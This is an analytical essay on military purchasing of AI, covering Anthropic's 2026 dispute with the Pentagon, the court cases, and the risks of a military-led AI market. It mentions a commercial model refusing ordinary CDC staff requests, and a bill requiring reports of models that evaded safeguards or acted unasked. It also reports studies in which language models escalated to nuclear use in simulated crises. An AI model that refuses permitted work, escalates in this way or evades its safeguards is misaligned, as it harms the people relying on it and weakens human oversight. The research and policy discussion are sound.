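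DW reported that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* also lists Oracle. It says the agreements permit "lawful operational use" and presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. If so, the Pentagon's preferred wording had become close to an industry standard within three months.

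Current military revenue is too small to explain these changes. OpenAI dropped its ban about 17 months before its $200 million award, and the first payment under that award was tiny. The prospect of much larger contracts explains the changes better and fits Belenzon and Cioaca's finding that companies do more research when they expect the government to buy the results. It is probably not the only reason. OpenAI says that the US military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it. The company also says it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI laboratories.

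A company can also rewrite a policy in an afternoon to keep a future customer interested, but it would need a stronger reason to spend billions of dollars training a general model around that customer's needs. The policy changes since 2024 are therefore good evidence that the prospect of military contracts affects developers' decisions, but weak evidence that it affects how they train their general models.

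## Can an AI developer refuse a military customer's terms?

A developer with enough civilian revenue can refuse, judging by Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic expected less than 1% of its revenue to come from the Pentagon, and it refused the Pentagon's terms despite the prospect of losing that business. But the government also used legal powers that do not depend on how much it buys, and one of the resulting bans is still in force. Other developers have taken over the work.

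### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin reviewed both sides' emails and sworn statements.

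Claude Gov came with looser rules than the public model. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic excluded two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

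In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put similar wording into all its AI contracts, so after that Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on production for national defence, to make it supply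 Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The talks continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, but they never reached one.

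### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, in Lin's court in San Francisco.

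| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on Pentagon purchases (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the measures | 8 April: the court declines to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin finds the measures unlawful | 25 September: the court upholds the designation, 2–1 |

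The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model deployed on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin found no evidence for this either. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond.

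The Washington judges took nearly the opposite view. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

This worry has some basis. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A refusal like that during a battle could be disastrous. But the contract terms in dispute did not cause those refusals, and the CDC was not using Claude Gov. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also stressed at the May hearing that AI is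 unpredictable and hard to inspect. That is true of every frontier model, and the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than the others. The designation therefore rests on distrust of the company, and the two courts disagree about how much evidence of untrustworthiness a defence secretary needs.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.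 Three cases are weak evidence, but the split decision and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

Until then, the surviving designation keeps defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon contracts, as MeriTalk explains. It does not stop them from using Claude for other work. An aircraft maker could use it to schedule deliveries to airlines but not to help design a fighter for the Air Force.

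### Who should decide what the military may do with AI?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a software supplier should not be able to forbid a military operation that the law permits, because the supplier is not accountable to the public. Voters can remove a government, and courts can stop it from breaking the law, but voters have no say over who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a careful version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

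*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a supplier can limit what commanders can do even if it has no bad intentions and never gives an order. It can do so by changing its policy, updating the model or threatening to withdraw it. Suppose a contract forbids autonomous weapons and a warship's crew wants to use the model in a system that shoots down incoming missiles. Someone has to decide whether the rule applies, and there may be only a minute to decide. According to Michael, Anthropic's executives said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them to get an exception.

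Anthropic could not have switched Claude off, so a captain who ignored the rule would have caused a contract dispute rather than a system failure. That makes the example less frightening than it sounds, but the military would still have had to choose between breaking a contract and giving up something the law allowed.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and may refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. A crane maker can refuse to supply a crane for lifting people, even where the law permits that use. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and his company had the test results to judge its reliability.

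His case on surveillance was different, because he thought AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of millions of people's movements but lack the analysts to follow them all. A capable model would remove that limit. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker one for a company to set the rule itself. A company may still reasonably decline to take part while Congress decides.

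The two arguments conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. If the Pentagon wants a model without these limits and Anthropic will not sell one, the Pentagon can buy from another company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so, and Lin wrote that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose. To justify excluding Anthropic from other companies' defence work as well, the government must also claim that Anthropic is dangerous. That is hard to believe, because the government threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying it, which it would hardly do if it really feared sabotage.

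The Pentagon's argument is much stronger when only one supplier can do the job, because that supplier's refusal then determines what the military can do. That was nearly the case in February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems.

### Market power and legal power

A customer has market power because it can take its money elsewhere, and that power grows with its share of the supplier's revenue. Anthropic expected about $150 million a year from the Pentagon, and at its 2026 growth rate it could replace that sum with a few days' growth in civilian sales. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would have had to accept the terms or close.

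A government's legal power does not depend on what it buys.

| Power | What it can do to a developer | In Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Buying elsewhere | Ends the developer's own military sales | The Pentagon moved its classified work to competitors |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Also keeps the developer's products out of other firms' defence work | Hegseth used two laws, and one designation survives |
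| Defense Production Act | May force the developer to supply the government | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| Export controls | Cut off foreign customers, including civilian ones | The government imposed them in June in a separate dispute, then lifted them |
| Security clearance | Decides whether the developer can do classified work at all | Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get one |

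These powers differ in how much of a developer's business they affect. A developer that loses its clearance loses only its classified work, which is little worse than losing the customer. Export controls can take away civilian revenue in dozens of countries. Hegseth's boycott would have reached even further. Taken literally, it applied to Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service and also works for the Pentagon.

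A legal threat can work even if it would probably fail in court. Suppose that accepting the military's terms would cost a developer $400 million a year in lost staff and customers, while refusing would cost it a $150 million contract, so it refuses. Now suppose the government also threatens measures that would cost the developer $3 billion, and the developer thinks the courts have an 80% chance of stopping them. Refusing then costs $150 million plus a fifth of $3 billion, or $750 million on average, so accepting becomes cheaper. Without the military contract, refusing would still cost $600 million on average, so the government could apply the same pressure to a company that had never sold it anything.

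Lin made a similar distinction. When the government acts as a customer, for instance by ending a contract, it has more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech. She found that a permanent ban across all federal agencies and a boycott by private companies were uses of "sovereign power, not contractual power", so the government could not claim that extra freedom.

Anthropic's dispute is good evidence that a state can put great pressure on a developer, but it is poor evidence for premise 4, which is about the influence that comes with paying for AI. State pressure and military money would reinforce each other if premise 1 came true. A developer with weak civilian sales would have less money to survive a ban while it waited for the courts, and losing the military contract would hurt it more.

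### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic also began to lose business outside the Pentagon. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies moved to stop using Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and defence contractors began looking for ways to do without Claude.

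Reuters reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions of dollars. In the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, however, the billions are a forecast of what Anthropic would lose in 2026 if the government enforced all the measures, which it has not been able to do since March.

Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled in two quarters, and in October the company filed to sell shares to the public. The government cited this growth as a sign that Anthropic had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company for most of that time. She was right about the wider boycott, which lasted less than four weeks. But the Washington designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic's growth is fairly strong evidence that a large developer can do without defence work.

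The refusal also brought Anthropic public support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on Anthropic's side from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Some customers may also have chosen Claude because of the refusal. The revenue figures cannot show how many, because Anthropic also released much stronger models in those months.

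The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes officials trying to work out how to adopt Mythos while government lawyers defended the ban. A developer can evidently refuse some terms and still keep a reluctant customer, as long as no competitor sells anything as good.

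*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the September ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what could trigger a designation. In theory, this could deter developers from selling to the military at all, since a company without a contract has no terms to dispute, but it has not done so yet. At least seven companies signed agreements for classified networks in May, two months after the designation.

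### Rivals took the work

According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. This was slightly behind schedule, because the 180 days allowed by a 5 March memo had ended on 1 September. There seems to be no later public figure, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished by the end of September.

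After Anthropic refused, the military lost one supplier for part of a year but kept the capability, and models from OpenAI and xAI now do much of what Claude did. The military may even have ended up with fewer restrictions. Claude Gov's contract had ruled out both disputed uses outright, whereas OpenAI's published limit on autonomous weapons goes no further than existing law and policy. Anthropic's refusal did not cause that loosening, since accepting the military's terms would also have removed the limits. The refusal may have helped OpenAI a little, because the public argument over surveillance made it easier for OpenAI to ask for stronger wording in March.

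One company's refusal can keep a capability from a military only if every other capable supplier refuses too. If four developers each had a 70% chance of refusing and decided independently, all four would refuse 24% of the time. With seven developers, the figure falls to 8%. Real developers watch each other, so one developer's public refusal could make the others more likely to refuse, or less likely if they see that developer punished for it.

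Michael says that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute. Wei and Shu want militaries not only to buy from several suppliers but also to treat models as replaceable parts and keep the rules, records and final approval in software that the state controls.

This is a better answer to the accountability problem than punishing suppliers, because it lets elected officials set policy without forcing anyone to sell. It also reduces the leverage of the next developer that objects. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months, partly because no other frontier model was in place on its classified networks. Once several models run side by side, the Pentagon could replace one much faster. A developer would then have real leverage only while its model could do something important that the others could not.

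## What risks would a military-led market for AI create?

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other developers supplied models with looser limits. If military customers came to pay for most frontier AI, or for the last part of each new model's cost, those limits would probably weaken further and outsiders would learn less about how the models perform. Such a market could also plausibly lead to an arms race, distrust between states, and governments that need fewer people to use force. Language models often escalate in simulated crises, but that danger comes from how a military uses AI, and it already exists even though armed forces supply at most about 3% of the leading developers' revenue.

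Such a market could also be safer than today's. Military customers may demand more reliable systems than civilians do, and developers would have less money, so they may build general systems more slowly.

### Weaker restraints

A military has good reasons to want AI systems that refuse fewer requests, as the Pentagon did when it proposed the "minimal refusal rates" wording to OpenAI. Bego expects the pressure to grow as companies come to rely on government contracts and governments come to rely on the companies. Both may then feel pushed to remove safeguards and rush a system into use.

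A model without those safeguards could harm people outside the military. If civilian revenue is small, the developer may find it cheaper to loosen the safeguards on its general model for everyone than to maintain a separate military version. Someone could also steal the military version and use it to hack hospitals or banks.

A stolen military model would give criminals a head start of only a few months, because free models usually catch up with the leading one in that time, and *Who Will Make Money on AI* notes that anyone with enough technical skill can remove their safeguards. Criminals could still do a lot of damage in those months with a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. The head start would be longer if military money had paid for a model that nobody else could match.

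### Secrecy

When a developer sells a model to the public, thousands of outsiders try to break it, and customers complain publicly when it fails. Neither happens when a model is used only on a classified network. Gertz and Kilcrease describe a similar problem in *Who Will Make Money on AI* with models that companies keep for their own use. Outsiders know less about what these models can do, and companies may spend less on safeguards for models they never expect to release.

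Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from failures. Suppose a targeting system makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 uses, and five military commands each use it 4,000 times. Most of them will probably never see the mistake, and one that does may dismiss it as a freak event. If they pooled their records, they would expect to find two cases. The Brennan Center says that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested, and warns that errors can compound, leading a system to mark civilians as targets and miss real threats.

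A closed institution can also fool itself. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in US blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents filled the system with bogus reports. Nobody could check VRYAN's predictions against past cases, because there had never been such an attack.

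Secrecy has a safety benefit too, since a model that only vetted users can reach is harder for criminals to misuse. The military can also test its models in private, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. Private testing would be enough if the testers were independent of the people who wanted to use the model. Governments could arrange this by giving outside researchers security clearances.

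### Racing

The table shows why two countries might both race to build military AI even if they would rather not. Each country ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A holds back | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| Country A races | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. They also have a reason to skip any safety test that takes time.

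This result holds only if officials value a lead over their rival more than mutual restraint. If they feared that a rushed system would kill their own people, they might rank mutual restraint 4 and racing alone 3. A would then hold back as long as it expected B to do the same, so the two countries could stop racing if each could verify the other's restraint. Such verification is mostly impossible for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

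Communication may help even without verification. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game with the same ranking as the table, but they chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played each version 20 times.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
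| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, but players can send messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

The known ending is so harmful because the players have no future peace to protect in the tenth and final round, so both should attack. Each expects this and therefore has no reason to wait in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave like the models. A real arms race also leaves more room to recover, since a country that falls behind one year can respond the next.

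Scharre doubts there is a spending race. He told Rodriguez that AI makes up about 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real competition is over which military learns to use it well. He said this before the Pentagon's 2027 request, which includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure alone, or about 3% of the total. If Congress approved that and China responded with similar spending, his objection would be much weaker.

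He worries more about a race in speed. If one side lets machines decide, its opponent may have to do the same to keep up, even if the machines decide badly. The fighting could then escalate within seconds, as share prices can collapse in a "flash crash", but nobody could suspend it the way stock exchanges suspend trading.

### Escalation in simulated crises

An AI planning assistant that recommends force too readily could push an exhausted staff towards war, even if a person makes every decision. Researchers test language models for this tendency by having them play national leaders in simulated crises.

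The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight copies of the same model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model without safety training. Its result is weak evidence about the "minimal refusal" models that militaries may want, because a developer can reduce refusals without removing all safety training.

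In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The table gives the share of games in which each model went at least this far.

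| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14% represents only two games, and the model did not choose all-out war in either. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, which turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. More worryingly, the models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

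*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models were far more restrained. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 questions, then asked each of eight models every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and using them in less than 2%.

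Some of the gap between the two studies comes from their counting methods. Payne counts every game in which the model used nuclear weapons at least once, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models and the setting. Payne's models could lose, and they faced an opponent that was also escalating.

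Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could not tell whether the answer was typical. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though this gap could reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias.

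In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think users can control much of this behaviour themselves. They repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, and told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Making the model's output less random reduced the score by 48%. They conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on these models in national security work.

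This is the best reply to the alarming results, but it is based on one small model. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which a commander would want to know before using such an instruction. Instructions can also make escalation more likely. When Jensen and colleagues told DeepSeek that the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, it chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often.

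Simulations of this kind cannot show how likely a real crisis is to end in war. The models choose from fixed lists, while real advisers can suggest other options or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so we can't tell whether experts would have been calmer. A military would also give a model its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its behaviour, and outsiders cannot test that version if it is classified. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so bad advice is a more realistic danger than an automatic launch.

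All the models in these studies were built mainly for civilian use. A military that paid for more of the development could, if it wanted, have models trained to escalate less.

### Fewer people who can refuse an order

A government that wants to use force against its own citizens needs soldiers to carry out its orders and officials to identify suspects, keep records and pass on instructions. If enough of them refuse, it cannot use that force. AI that did their work would let leaders act with the consent of far fewer people.

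Scharre explained to Rodriguez that armies are divided into battalions, companies, platoons and squads because one person cannot direct 10,000 soldiers. Drones that coordinated themselves would need much less of this structure. Scharre was discussing military efficiency, but removing layers of command would also remove people who could refuse an illegal order. If an order has to pass through ten officers, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, all ten will obey only 11% of the time. With two officers, both will obey 64% of the time. Real officers watch each other, so both mass obedience and mass refusal are more likely than this calculation suggests.

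People also sometimes break the rules for good reasons. In 1983 the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that the US had fired five missiles. His orders were to report it, but he judged that it was a false alarm because a real attack would involve many more missiles, and he was right. A machine that followed those orders would have reported the warning.

A person can also remain formally in charge but have little left to decide. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents built on language models choose for themselves when to ask a human. Even if programmers write a rule about when the agent must ask, the language model has to interpret it.

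Military demand would make this risk worse because armies pay for systems that replace soldiers. A model that rarely refused orders would also remove one of the few remaining obstacles to illegal ones. But this is the most speculative of the risks. Most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, and Scharre expects the shift to large autonomous swarms to take decades, although AI has improved very quickly since he said so. Human soldiers are also an unreliable safeguard, since they have carried out many terrible orders. The risk still deserves early attention because citizens would find it very hard to remove a government that no longer needed their cooperation.

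### Distrust and rival technology blocs

When technology companies work closely with their own country's military, customers in other countries may stop trusting them. Bego points out that the US already distrusts Chinese companies for this reason. Under its policy of "civil–military fusion", China expects private firms to help modernise its armed forces. DeepSeek's models, for example, support some of the Chinese military's experiments with drones. American officials cite the policy to justify export controls.

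Other countries could come to see American companies the same way. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after the US imposed sanctions on the court. A government that fears similar treatment has one more reason to want sovereign AI. Bego thinks the world could eventually split into blocs with incompatible technology, which would make it less stable and more exposed to political crises.

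General systems make the distrust harder to resolve. Alan Hickey, writing at OpenAI, explains in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that other states struggle to tell whether a general model serves civilian or military purposes because adapting it is so easy. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also sort casualties on a battlefield. So a country may see a rival's new data centre as a threat even if the rival built it for hospitals.

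This suggests that models shared by military and civilian users create more suspicion than separate ones. If militaries bought only narrow drone software, rivals would have less reason to worry about each other's civilian AI. They would trust each other less if civilians paid for most of a general model and a fairly small military payment covered the rest.

Hickey looks for remedies in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles whatever warheads they carried, so inspectors did not have to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones. He suggests similar limits on particular weapons, along with agreed red lines and more information sharing. Limits on weapons look more practical than limits on AI models, because inspectors can count missile launchers but cannot see what a model is for.

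Bego expects a divided market to bring more suppliers, a wider choice of products and less dependence on a few American and Chinese firms. Many countries wanted their own AI for economic reasons before security became the main concern, so military demand would speed up a split that has already begun.

### Would military customers demand safer AI?

Gertz and Kilcrease argue in *Who Will Make Money on AI* that the safety of AI depends partly on how much of the harm falls on the customer, because companies build what their customers want. Consumers worry about hackers stealing their own data, but much less about a product that makes everyone else less secure. Businesses are more careful, because a failure can damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit, and they want to understand a model before they let it make decisions.

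One view is that governments should be the most careful customers, because errors in their systems can kill people and because governments would suffer more from a catastrophe than any company would. They can also write safety requirements into their contracts, which may become industry standards.

This argument is persuasive about reliability. Generals do not want missiles that might turn back on their own side, and the Pentagon spent months on security tests before it let staff use ChatGPT. But a reliable system does whatever its owner orders, including things it should not do. Gertz and Kilcrease accept this, and name misuse by governments as a risk that private customers do not create. Military customers might therefore reduce accidents but make deliberate misuse easier.

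Military demand might not make AI more reliable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that Cold War engineers worked out how much risk society would accept from nuclear systems, and that defence systems still have to meet such thresholds. Nobody has agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI, so a military can call a system safe enough without having to meet one. According to a CNAS commentary (2026), Pentagon buyers could accept more risk from newer, venture-backed suppliers, though "risk" here may mean late delivery as much as danger to people.

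Rivalry can also make military buyers less careful. A commander must weigh the risk of using a poor system against the risk of having none while the enemy has one. In peacetime, the first risk will often seem greater, but a war could quickly reverse that. Courts also rarely hold armed forces liable for mistakes in battle, so they lack one of the main reasons businesses have to be careful. Military customers would probably demand more testing than consumers do, but it is unclear whether they would demand more than banks or hospitals do.

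### Would a military-led market slow development?

One argument is that a military-led market would give researchers more years to learn how to control general systems before anyone built very powerful ones. If civilians stopped paying for better models, the industry would lose most of its money, and the US military budget could probably support only one frontier developer. Fewer companies would train fewer large models, and much of the military money would go to drones and other narrow systems.

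Whether a military-led market speeds up or slows down AI development depends on what it is compared with. Suppose developers release a new generation of models every year when civilian demand is strong, every three years when it is weak, and every two years when it is weak but the military also spends money on AI. Development in the military-led market would be slower than today because civilian demand had collapsed, but faster than it would be without military spending.

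The slowdown might also be small if governments afraid of losing the AI race kept spending heavily, which Bego thinks is possible. Extra time helps only if researchers can use it, and most safety researchers could not study the most capable models if those existed only on classified networks.

A military-led market would probably slow the development of general AI if civilian demand had collapsed. If civilian demand had fallen only slightly short, military spending would keep development close to its old speed, so this argument would give little reassurance.

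### Remedies

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would have to tell the Pentagon, among other things:

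- how they protect their models, and who has access to the weights;
- about any theft, sabotage or unauthorised access;
- about past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for.

They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights. They would have seven days to report serious flaws or worrying behaviour by a model, starting when they found that the problem was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

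The bill would help most with theft and with secrecy between companies and the Pentagon. Of its sponsors, Banks stresses foreign spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". The bill's text is closer to Banks's description, because it puts duties on the companies and does not limit what the military may do with a model. The reports would go to the Pentagon rather than the public.

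Which contracts the rules cover could depend on how they measure a contract's value. A threshold based on maximum value would cover the 2025 prototype agreements, but one based on money committed would not have covered OpenAI's, at least at first.

*Who Will Make Money on AI* recommends that governments use their purchases to reward safe and secure AI. It also calls for clearer legal liability, support for AI insurance, and a requirement that companies tell the government about certain severe risks, especially those from models they use only internally. Liability and insurance would mostly affect civilian sales, so purchasing rules matter more for military AI.

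A purchasing rule based on the crisis studies could require the Pentagon to test a planning assistant before buying it. The Pentagon would ask each crisis question many times, vary the order of the options and the country involved, and reject a model whose advice switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, DeepSeek's advice switched in this way on 42% of crisis questions and Gemini's on 13%. Consistency would not be enough, because Gemini also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model tested. The Pentagon would need to test the exact version it planned to use, with testers who did not report to the officers who wanted it.

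At its present share of developers' revenue, the Pentagon could probably get such tests for its own version of a model but could not force a developer to change the general version. In a military-led market it could do both, but it could also demand models that refuse fewer requests. Congress could influence how the Pentagon uses this power by making independent tests a condition of funding.
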